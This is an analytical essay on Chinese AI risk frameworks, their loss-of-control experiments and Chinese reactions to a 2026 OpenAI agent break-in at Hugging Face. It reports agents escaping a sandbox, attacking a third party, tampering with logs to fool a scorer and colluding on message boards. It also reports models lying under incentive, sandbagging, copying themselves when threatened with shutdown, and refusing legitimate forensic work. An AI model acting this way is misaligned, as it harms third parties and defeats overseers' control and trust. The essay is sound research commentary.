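Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. It is separate from TC260's similarly named framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for models whose parameters anyone can download and describes its six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results against the thresholds, reduces the risks and decides who is responsible for managing them.

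The thresholds are either red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, or yellow lines, which give early warning of those outcomes. The framework has red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The idea of using red and yellow lines goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed only basic testing for models below the yellow line and much stricter checks above it. The title refers to a graph of capability against safety, where a 45-degree line means that both grow at the same pace.

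The laboratory's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used the lines to sort models into zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Evaluators decide the zone by considering the test score along with where the model will run, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require. For example, a model that can start copies of itself is little threat on a laptop with no network connection, but more worrying in a data centre where it holds an administrator's password. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues add society's resilience to harm as a fourth consideration. They also want more cautious thresholds, because a developer can't recall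 a model that people have already downloaded.

The 2025 report covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most models were rated green for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were rated yellow.

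The zones are easy to explain to a manager or an official, but assigning a model to one takes a lot of judgement because nobody knows how scores on an honesty test correspond to the chance of losing control. Other frameworks also require judgement. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), classes a model as critical if the developer assesses that the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.

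### How little bad data makes a model dishonest

In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of the seven areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested models available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the main Chinese models.

The laboratory had already tested deception in 2025. In one experiment, researchers asked models a neutral question to find out what they believed, then asked again in a situation that rewarded a false answer. About 83 per cent of the models gave the false answer. In another, researchers told models to aim for a particular low score on a general knowledge test. The models that were best at following instructions were also best at underperforming. The researchers had asked for the low score, so the result only shows ability, but a model that can hit a target score could also hide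 what it knows.

In new experiments, Liu and colleagues studied how ordinary training might make a model dishonest. They further trained four open-weight models on answers about mathematics, code or medicine, some correct, some subtly wrong and some badly wrong, then tested the models' honesty on unrelated questions. Training on wrong answers made all four models more dishonest, and subtle errors often increased dishonesty as much as severe ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because it appears even though nobody trained the model to deceive.

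The team next mixed wrong medical answers into a fixed set of clean training examples, in shares from 50 per cent down to 1 per cent. Lowering the share reduced dishonesty only a little. Even at 1 per cent, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was about 30 percentage points more dishonest than before the training, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B about 24 points.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the bad data. Any further training, even on good examples, can change how a model behaves under pressure, so the right comparison is with a model trained only on the clean set. Liu and colleagues included such a control in their design, but their written results compare each model with its original version and give no figure for the control. If clean training alone added 20 points, the last 1 per cent of bad data would look much less alarming.

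In a third experiment, simulated users with biased preferences rated their conversations with a model, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations those users liked. The model became less honest than one trained on the preferences of normal users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real people are noisier and less consistent than simulated ones. This is still the most realistic of the three designs, because companies do train models on user feedback.

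The results also raise the question of whether releasing a model's weights increases the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that it does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But they also warn that harmless-looking retraining can weaken a model's safety training, and anyone can retrain a downloaded model. If retraining can also make a model dishonest, then release has at least some effect on a behaviour that researchers treat as a warning sign. The omission is still defensible for now, because dishonesty falls far short of escape from human control.

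### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

An agent with long-term memory can save records of jobs that went well and look them up when a similar job arrives. For example, if customers praised an agent every time it offered a refund, it may start to offer refunds that company rules forbid. Liu and colleagues call this kind of drift "misevolution".

Researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a record of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. Another model then judged whether the agent's response was unsafe. Without the record, the 11 models tested gave almost no unsafe responses outside sales. With it, ten of them responded unsafely in at least 90 per cent of the customer service cases. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields.

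Two further experiments dealt with tools. In 25 cases, an agent built a tool for one job and then faced a similar but more sensitive job. Depending on the model, it reused the tool with unsafe results in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. In 371 cases, the agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a repository containing malicious code. The models used it in 82 to 95 per cent of cases.

The researchers then tried the easiest remedy, adding a written safety reminder to the agent's instructions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for eight of the models.

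| Model | Customer service, with memory | The same, with a reminder | Malicious code | The same, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 70 | 95 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 60 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 94 | 65 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 | 80 | 82 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 | 90 | 80 | 88 | 87 |

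Claude and Gemini could evidently recognise malicious code, since one reminder almost eliminated the problem, but they didn't check for it unless told to. The reminder helped the Chinese models much less, and none of them fell below 60 per cent. They may have been worse at spotting the code or less inclined to follow the reminder, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The memory results need more caution because the samples are tiny. Forty cases in four fields leave about ten per field, so one case moves a rate by about ten points. Liu and colleagues describe a "backfire" effect in which the reminder raised Kimi K2's unsafe rate in sales from 80 to 100 per cent, a difference of two cases. The evidence from the GitHub experiment is much stronger.

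The laboratory classifies both experiments as uncontrolled AI research and development, which it defines as a model appearing to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. But an agent that copies a popular refund policy isn't necessarily hiding anything. Its behavior is closer to *shikong* (失控) in the weak sense of a malfunction, and a manager who notices the refunds can delete the memory. The GitHub result more closely resembles the poisoned plugins that CNCERT warned about in March.

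### OpenClaw agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site on which AI agents, mostly running OpenClaw, post, comment and vote. Liu and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on it for 48 hours. Each agent could rewrite its SOUL file, a text file containing its basic instructions. The researchers feared that an agent might read other agents' posts, adopt their ideas and gradually rewrite its SOUL file in ways that made it less safe.

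Agents on weaker models read the posts and changed little in their files, while those on MiniMax-M2.1 edited theirs heavily. Agents that started with strict security instructions mostly left those instructions unchanged, which suggests that a user can limit the drift in advance with a well-written file.

The researchers then gave four models the file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten and ran 30 prompt-injection tests on each model. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 on DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one on each of the other two models.

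The test doesn't show that agent communities are safe. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks, and the researchers suspect that people had interfered with the content. Reading warnings about scams for two days may well make an agent more careful, but reading a forum full of get-rich schemes might have a different effect. The test also used one agent's rewritten file for all four models, so it doesn't show how each model would have rewritten the file.

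In the experiment, OpenClaw agents saved what they had learned in six forms, including logs, program code and skill files. Liu and colleagues tested only the SOUL file because the others were hard to reproduce. A company that follows TC260's advice to review an agent's memory could also check only the SOUL file and miss a change stored in a script.

### Self-replication, from Fudan to Shanghai

Self-replication is the best-known Chinese test of loss of control. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. The system running on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials, and the one running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90 per cent. A follow-up in 2025 reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems.

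Critics objected to the setup because the researchers had told the systems to replicate and given them the means to run commands, and the model's files were already on the machine. Replicating under those conditions is roughly like installing a program by copying a folder and starting it. The systems didn't have to steal anything, break through any security or find a computer to run on. The Fudan team replied in part with the follow-up, in which it described some cases of copying without an explicit instruction. More basically, it argued that the ability is itself a warning sign. That is reasonable, but an ability to copy files on request doesn't justify headlines about escape.

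Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests do not instruct agents to copy themselves. They use Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many computers and starts or stops copies as needed. In the 2025 test, an agent had to keep an overloaded service running, and copying itself was one way to do so. Some models made far more copies than they needed, while others stayed within their limits. Most interestingly, in a variation of the test, a threat of shutdown could lead an agent to copy itself even though the researchers had forbidden it, which shows an unwelcome tendency to replicate.

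The 2026 test put agents under constant pressure. An automatic process kept removing copies of the agent's service to free up resources. Liu and colleagues ran it on 21 model versions, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how many stages each completed:

1. The agent notices that copies are disappearing.
2. It decides to do something about it.
3. It starts at least one new copy.
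4. It sets up a separate deployment that the automatic process does not touch.

Eighteen of the 21 models reached the third stage in at least some trials, but only seven reached the fourth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the fourth stage most often, in 70 per cent of trials. Mistral Small started new copies in every trial but never moved them out of danger. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the most surplus copies but reached the fourth stage in only 20 per cent of trials.

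Liu and colleagues describe these agents as facing "existential threats" and adopting survival strategies, but the wording of the prompt suggests that the agents were following instructions. They were told that keeping the service available was their "primary mission", that copies might disappear, and that they should take "appropriate measures" if this happened. A human engineer with the same instructions would also have started new copies, and that would not be evidence of self-preservation.

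The surplus copies are better evidence of a problem because nobody had asked for them, but even these look more like confusion than ambition. One model created the same deployment twice without checking whether the first attempt had worked. Another saw that the old service was still shrinking and built a second replacement, although the first was healthy. Data centre operators should worry about this because a confused agent can use up a lot of computing power, but they can solve the problem with a quota.

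The laboratory's test also does not match its definition of self-replication, which requires copying the model's weights along with its code and software environment. The weights of Claude and GPT-4o stay on their developers' servers, so agents using those models can only have copied the program that sends requests to the model. Anthropic or OpenAI could have stopped every copy at once by cancelling an access key.

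### Concordia AI's risk indices

The laboratory's reports each assess models at one point in time. Concordia AI tries to follow the same risks over time with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which first reported in late 2025. Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covers models from 15 developers and four types of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform scores what a model can do and how safely it behaves separately, then uses both scores to calculate a risk index. A capable model with weak safeguards gets a worse index than an equally capable one that refuses harmful requests.

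The record index for loss of control rose by 50 per cent in a year, more than the index for any other category. It tracks the riskiest model so far, so it cannot fall even if every developer improves. The averages and the differences between companies are more informative. For example, the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while xAI's Grok rose sharply on loss of control.

The platform has since reported faster increases in risk. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

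A severalfold rise in the index means either that models are doing worse on the tests Concordia chose or that they have become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. The second reading fits the stagnation reported in May. The index is not a probability, so the danger has not necessarily risen by the same factor. The August figures came with a new version of the platform, so they should be compared with the 50 per cent rise of 2025 only after checking that the tests are the same.

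The first version relied on an honesty test as a proxy for loss of control, on the reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Honesty is worth tracking, but it is an imperfect proxy because a chatbot with no tools can lie without escaping human control, and an agent could honestly announce that it is about to delete a database.

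Concordia AI is involved in the framework, the platform and the newsletter, so the view in all three that loss of control deserves more attention is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

### Other meanings of the problem

Tsinghua CISS distinguished between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and one that people can no longer manage. Some researchers have focused on the first without using honesty or self-replication to measure it.

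A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile studies what it calls "toxic proactivity", in which an agent pursues a task so aggressively that it acts maliciously. According to AI Safety in China, the team put ten leading models in dilemmas where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Some falsified logs or hid errors when shutdown seemed possible, and some broke rules to benefit the person they were working for. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misconduct, but it made the agents more likely to break a rule openly and justify it than to deceive.

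An agent that breaks rules to serve its user is hard to classify under any definition of loss of control. If it cheats a supplier to save its employer money, the employer may be satisfied with how well it follows instructions. The agent is then under its user's control but not society's, and it would pass a test that measures only whether it obeys its user.

A Fudan team around the computer scientist Yang Min, who also worked on the self-replication studies, built AutoControl Arena, which generates test environments automatically. The team found that weaker agents do harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learn to disguise misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. If that pattern holds, the clumsy copying in Shanghai's self-replication test is a poor guide to newer models, which would make fewer mistakes but whose remaining failures would be harder to notice.

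At the 2025 World AI Conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned of a still larger risk, loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's conference report, *Special Edition*. The laboratory has a category for uncontrolled AI research, but the experiments in that category look for deception and drift. They do not measure whether AI is speeding up AI research faster than people can follow.

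### How far do the tests reach?

The most common complaint about these experiments is that they are artificial. In the toxic proactivity study, for instance, the researchers designed every task so that an honest agent had to give up. Real tasks are rarely like that. Suppose one office task in 10,000 poses such a dilemma and an agent misbehaves in 65 per cent of them, or about 65 times per million tasks. A single office would almost never see this happen, but a company whose agents carry out ten million tasks a day would have about 650 incidents daily. An artificial test can therefore reveal a real danger, but only when combined with an estimate of how often the situation arises, which the Chinese studies don't provide.

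Liu and colleagues accept that their scenarios can't capture the full complexity of real use. They add that their tests may understate the risk, because a determined attacker would prompt a model more skilfully than they did and might get worse behaviour out of it. This is a good reply when the threat is an attacker, but a weaker one for spontaneous misbehaviour, because the more researchers prompt a model, the less spontaneous its behaviour becomes.

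A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. In 2025 the laboratory addressed this by telling models in one condition that they were under evaluation and in another that they were deployed without monitoring. Most behaved much the same in both. Some advanced reasoning models gave more harmful answers when told they were unmonitored, which the laboratory rated as a moderate tendency to deceive. The comparison assumes that the models believed what they were told. A model that recognized both conditions as tests would behave equally well in each, and the laboratory would find no sign of deception.

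A model that recognises an obviously staged crisis may also treat it as a puzzle and play along, leading researchers to record a danger that doesn't exist. AutoControl Arena reduces this problem by running files, databases and tools as real code, and using a language model only for dialogue and other flexible parts. This makes the agent less likely to notice contradictions in the environment, though it can still suspect a test when the environment is consistent.

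The largest gap in these studies is that they rarely test the second half of the Tsinghua definition. In almost all of them, the researchers count lies, unsafe refunds or extra copies, then end the trial without trying to stop the agent. They learn whether the agent broke a rule but not whether a person could have corrected it afterwards. The self-replication test comes closest because a process kept removing the agent's copies, but the people who ran that process had also ordered the agent to keep the service alive.

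A group at Tianjin University has developed AIR, a system for responding to agent failures. AIR detects an incident, guides the agent through containing the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. AI Safety in China reports that it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at each step. That is encouraging for ordinary accidents such as a wrongly deleted file, but AIR makes repairs through the agent's own tools, so the result applies to agents that cooperate with their own correction.

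## How did Chinese writers read the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents?

Chinese laboratories study loss of control in staged settings, but in July 2026 an American test produced a real case. OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could attack software. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Without being told to, they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

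*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the break-in. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both American AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information, but it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

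The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, but the attack did not improve their scores. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the agents' search for ready-made solutions, and adds that the company's scorer never made the check they expected.

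Chinese writers who commented in July knew little about this. They mostly described one or two models escaping to steal the answers, and several named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had just released. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to that model. An unreleased internal model was the main one involved.

### Goals without malice

Several Chinese experts blamed the break-in on the way the model pursued its goal. Huang Wenhong of CCID, a research institute under MIIT, told Science and Technology Daily that the model had no conscious wish to exceed its authority, but had the ability to do so and a motive that came from the task itself (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”*). He added that AI cannot tell right from wrong. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* similarly said that the motive was simply to "pass the test", and that a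 system that pursues goals on its own may use any means it judges effective. 雷科技's *OpenAI Agent失控108个小时* ("OpenAI's agent out of control for 108 hours") told readers that the AI had not suddenly developed a desire to rule the world.

In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("As AI 'crosses the line', how can countries hold the boundary together?"), a television report posted by the broadcaster of Qingzhou, a city in Shandong, Beijing-AISI head Zeng Yi said such methods might come from the internet, where models learn from many examples of people solving problems through immoral shortcuts. He said developers had not done enough 价值校准 ("value calibration") to teach the models that these methods were forbidden. In his view, the system did not intend to harm anybody, but its way of solving the problem was unacceptable, and he called this the real risk of AI.

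The transcripts don't fit either explanation perfectly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. These agents could tell right from wrong at least well enough to label their actions, so telling a model more clearly what is forbidden may achieve less than Zeng hopes, because the harder problem is getting the model to follow a rule it can already state.

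### The sandbox and the company

Other writers blamed the test environment. NSFOCUS argued that OpenAI's decision to switch off its usual safeguards led directly to the escape. 雷科技 compared that decision to taking off a seat belt. It accepted that a hacking test is pointless if the model keeps refusing to hack, but said the isolation then had to be strong enough. In CBINEWS's trade press report *Hugging Face与OpenAI就越界入侵对话* (2026), unnamed security experts listed a badly configured sandbox (an isolated test environment) among the human errors.

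This reading was reasonable in July but looked less complete in August. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, during training in May, so the settings chosen for a July evaluation can't explain why it first appeared.

OpenAI was the easiest party to criticise. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI模型失控始末* (2026) reported, citing a Reuters investigation, that the company took at least a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not name any.

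The company's later account was more damaging in one respect, because it showed that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Yicai's *AI智能体“组团作弊”* (2026) ("AI agents 'team up to cheat'") reported another missed chance to Chinese business readers. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of the model's reasoning was not running, and that it could have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke in.

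Zeng said that companies' self-regulation had failed, and so had government supervision in the country where the break-in happened. He believed that solid guardrails and outside oversight would prevent most such cases. He wants neutral bodies between governments and companies to look for problems the companies have missed. Zeng runs an institute that could do such work, so he has an interest in the proposal, but OpenAI's failure to connect its own warnings in May and July is good evidence for it.

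### Rivalry and the Chinese "rescue"

State media gave an account more flattering to China. On 22 July the Global Times published *前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场* (2026) ("Unprecedented AI loss-of-control accident! China comes to the rescue"). Hugging Face had asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then installed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers. The next day, *OpenAI 大模型失控，中方救场* (2026), on the state news site 中国经济网, repeated much of the story word for word.

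Both articles overstate the Chinese model's role when they credit it with helping to 成功化解 ("successfully resolve") the intrusion. 崔 and NSFOCUS describe GLM-5.2's work as forensic, meaning that it reconstructed what the attacker had done. 中国经济网 itself reports, earlier in the same article, that Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity. The model was useful to the investigators, and the American models' refusals were a real failure. Huang drew the more careful lesson that filters should account for who is asking and why, instead of refusing everything that looks sensitive.

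The Global Times also used the episode against an OpenAI executive who had said that China's open models would cause technology to run out of control. The refusals do show why defenders want a model they can run themselves, but attackers can run such a model too, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own agents soon. Neither "rescue" article addresses whether a Chinese model would have behaved better in the same test.

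Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, blamed competition in a broader sense. He told China Newsweek, in *巨头慌了* (2026) ("The giants are panicking"), that people were overrating the risk of losing control of AI because it is still a tool. He saw a contest between people over a new technical ability, which companies and states were all joining. He urged governments to embrace the technology because AI now finds software flaws far more efficiently than human experts, and the same skill serves attack and defence.

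No rival company or state took part in this attack, so competition doesn't explain it, though it may explain why companies build such models and test them in a hurry. Liu also called for more detailed laws limiting what agents may do in different situations. He reasoned that a model can get round a particular ban through a series of steps that each look harmless. That is a strong argument for judging an agent's whole course of action, but it doesn't settle who should compensate a victim such as Hugging Face.

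Chinese officials mostly approached the subject indirectly. Xi Jinping's remarks on loss of control at the World AI Conference were probably too early to be a response, since the conference was under way by 19 July and OpenAI did not admit its role until 21 July. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that he had already given a warning in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

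Four days later, the state issued two rather different messages. TC260 released Framework 3.0, whose text boxes describe models breaking out of tests. At the Foreign Ministry, a reporter asked about calls by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for AI companies to slow down, and the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) served nobody's interests, according to Xinhua. On 15 September, Bloomberg asked him to elaborate, and he said that China had noted the remarks of people in the American industry, the news site Guancha reported in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) ("China responds again on AI risk").

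The two positions are compatible, since TC260 was telling companies how to manage a risk, while Guo was answering American executives who wanted to slow development. But the contrast suggests that Chinese officials are more willing to discuss a misbehaving agent as an engineering problem than as a reason to slow development.

### The UN panel's brief on Chinese television

On 21 September the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which reviewed the break-in. The panel's earlier *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* had covered opportunities and risks in general. According to the Qingzhou broadcast, the new brief's title referred to the risk of losing human control. The brief described agents that broke out of isolation, deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, without human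 instruction at any step.

According to the broadcast, the agents deceived 评估人员 (evaluation staff). But Greenblatt wrote in a summary that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They usually tried to deceive the automated scorer. This difference affects how worried a viewer should be, because an agent that tries to fool a scorer may still answer a person's questions honestly.

Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told viewers that agents on both sides of an attack-and-defence exercise had wandered off the battlefield in search of knowledge, but there was no opposing team. Each agent's task was to find a way to exploit a piece of software. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS made the more useful point that discussions at the United Nations had become more concrete because experts, who had previously relied mostly on scenarios, could now investigate a real case.

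The programme then discussed a second case, in Australia, where the prime minister had announced that week that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health insurance statistics portal without permission in June, and that OpenAI had not told the government until 10 September. Liu Dian warned that police systems or traffic lights could be next, although he did not think the danger was immediate.

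The second half of the programme presented Framework 3.0 as China's contribution to solving the problem, highlighting human approval at key decisions and a unique identity for every agent. Zeng supported the focus on an agent's whole life cycle and the use of identities, which would let investigators identify the agents involved in an incident. The brief thus supported both a call for international cooperation and a favourable account of Chinese regulation.

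Those measures would have helped OpenAI's investigators more than they would have hindered the agents. The agents used routes that OpenAI did not know were open, so they would probably never have reached an approval step. One agent did plan to wait and "ask permission", but it meant to ask the agent leading the attack.

### One event in two vocabularies

A security engineer and an alignment researcher could both describe the break-in accurately without using the same words.

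| What happened | As a breach of permissions | As misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages | The barriers between separate test environments failed | Agents stuck on their own tasks took up one another's goals |
| They attacked Hugging Face | They used access that nobody had authorised | They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and continued |
| They tampered with records of their actions | They could change some logs that should have been out of reach | They wanted cheating to look like honest work |
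| OpenAI noticed days later | The security alarms came too late | No working monitor caught the plans in the agents' written reasoning |

The first description implies remedies such as stronger isolation, fewer permissions, protected logs and faster alarms. The second implies changing the training that rewarded cheating, teaching a model to stop when a task looks impossible, and researching causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. OpenAI is pursuing both kinds of remedy, with more isolated sandboxes, stricter alignment requirements and more monitoring of reasoning.

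The events of early July are the best evidence that permissions alone don't fully describe the risk. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI closed a known route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Such repairs don't last long if the agents keep looking for new gaps. But nobody can yet prove that training has removed that tendency, so a company would be reckless to rely on training alone.

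Most of the Chinese writers mix the language of permissions with the language of misalignment. Their everyday words for the event, 越界 ("crossing a boundary") and 越狱 ("jailbreak"), come from the first, while *shikong* (loss of control) fits either. After the August reports, the press borrowed more from the language of misalignment. Yicai wrote of group cheating, and 新智元's *OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026) described a "swarm" whose members practised "self-sacrifice". "Self-sacrifice" is a rather dramatic term for what the agents did, which was to risk failing their own test tasks to gather information for the others.

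The experts often trace the cause to the system's goals and then recommend controls on its permissions. Huang attributed the attack to a motive that came from the task, but he recommended constant monitoring, automatic isolation and circuit breakers. He also advised companies to limit every agent's permissions and treat it as a potential insider threat, a term that security workers usually use for an employee who misuses legitimate access. This comparison lets Huang use familiar access controls while assuming, as an alignment researcher would, that the agent may work against its owner.

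Liu Zhiyuan thought the risk of loss of control was overrated. He still wanted companies to give models a basic awareness of safety, which Western researchers would call alignment, so that the models would not invade privacy, harm others or break the law on their own initiative.

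## What do Chinese state security and military writers fear from agents?

On September 13, 2026, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a text on AI by its minister, who wrote about rivalry between great powers and barely mentioned agents. Four days later, the ministry told the public how a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a website and taught one another to evade restrictions. Around the same time, the armed forces' newspaper was publishing essays on how far commanders should rely on machines.

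### Warnings to the public

The ministry's advice to the public is often about secrets leaking out of China. After publishing its OpenClaw manual in March, it warned developers about relay services in June, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so some developers pay these services to forward their requests abroad and return the answers. The ministry feared back doors, privacy breaches and illicit trade in data.

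A relay is riskier for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent may send files and code with its requests, and it acts on the replies. A dishonest relay operator could copy them and insert a command into a reply, which the agent would then carry out with its user's permissions.

The 17 September warning was about agents that nobody had hijacked. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), agents working on test tasks in May and June turned a German programmers' wiki into a private message board. They posted more than 10,000 messages, including test answers and ways to get around the limits of their environments. When the wiki's administrators started clearing pages, some agents warned the others, made backup pages or gave out new addresses.

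The ministry wrote that one agent that crosses a line may still be controllable, but that a large group can share each member's tricks and "upgrade" together. "Upgrade" is too strong a word, because reading a trick on a web page doesn't change the underlying model. An agent can use the trick while the text is in its context or saved memory, but a fresh copy that never reads the page won't have it. Clearing the pages was therefore a sensible response.

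The ministry also criticised the slow disclosure. The company had noticed the activity within weeks but issued no specific public warning, and similar activity reportedly appeared on another platform within months. The ministry advised users to limit an agent's permissions and data, stop it immediately if it does something unauthorised, and keep the records. That advice helps an agent's owner, but the wiki's administrators could not stop OpenAI's agents and could only delete what the agents wrote.

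### The minister's six risks

The minister, Chen Yixin (2026), made the strategic argument in *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* ("Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development"), published in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace* (中国网信). He is also the ministry's Party secretary, so the article carries much more authority than a WeChat post. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (English version by David Cowhig, 2026, in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*) and lists six risks.

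| Risk | Chen Yixin's examples | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyber attack and defence | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI data-gathering by foreign spies; Chinese users of foreign AI; flaws in "lobster" agents | Spies, careless users and weak software |
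| Technological monopoly | Export controls, blacklists of companies and closed models | Certain countries |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | No particular opponent |
| Warfare | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Whoever has the better algorithms |

Chen Yixin mentions agents by name only under espionage, writing that "lobster" tools such as OpenClaw have "structural problems" that can let outsiders take remote control of a device's permissions and can leak users' sensitive information. The six risks do not include loss of control over AI, although OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in less than two months earlier.

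Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the minister named the two American models without accusing anyone of using them against China. Martin adds that he did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Leaked documents reported earlier in the year appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with them.

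China Daily's English-language article *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists the minister's remedies, including stronger security reviews, a national platform for monitoring AI risks, research into chips and basic software, and AI-specific laws. The platform could also detect agents that misbehave without an enemy's help, depending on what the ministry decides to measure.

### AI in the national security doctrine

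Minister Chen Yixin's list follows the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观), a doctrine Xi Jinping introduced in 2014. The doctrine extends national security beyond borders and armies to the economy, culture, technology and many other fields. It puts political security first, above all the Communist Party's hold on power. This helps explain why Chen's list puts forged videos before cyberattacks.

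The doctrine also covers accidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that a Politburo study session in February 2025 placed AI risks under "public security", alongside natural disasters, workplace safety, and food and drug safety. In the same week, a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. An agent that damaged a hospital's records by mistake would fit under these headings, because they don't require a hostile actor.

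Under the doctrine, falling behind in AI is also a security risk. Concordia describes a December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, that listed deepfakes, cyberattacks and developing AI more slowly than other countries among the technology's risks. The essay rejected "development first, governance later" and acknowledged that scientific innovation could trigger catastrophes, but did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

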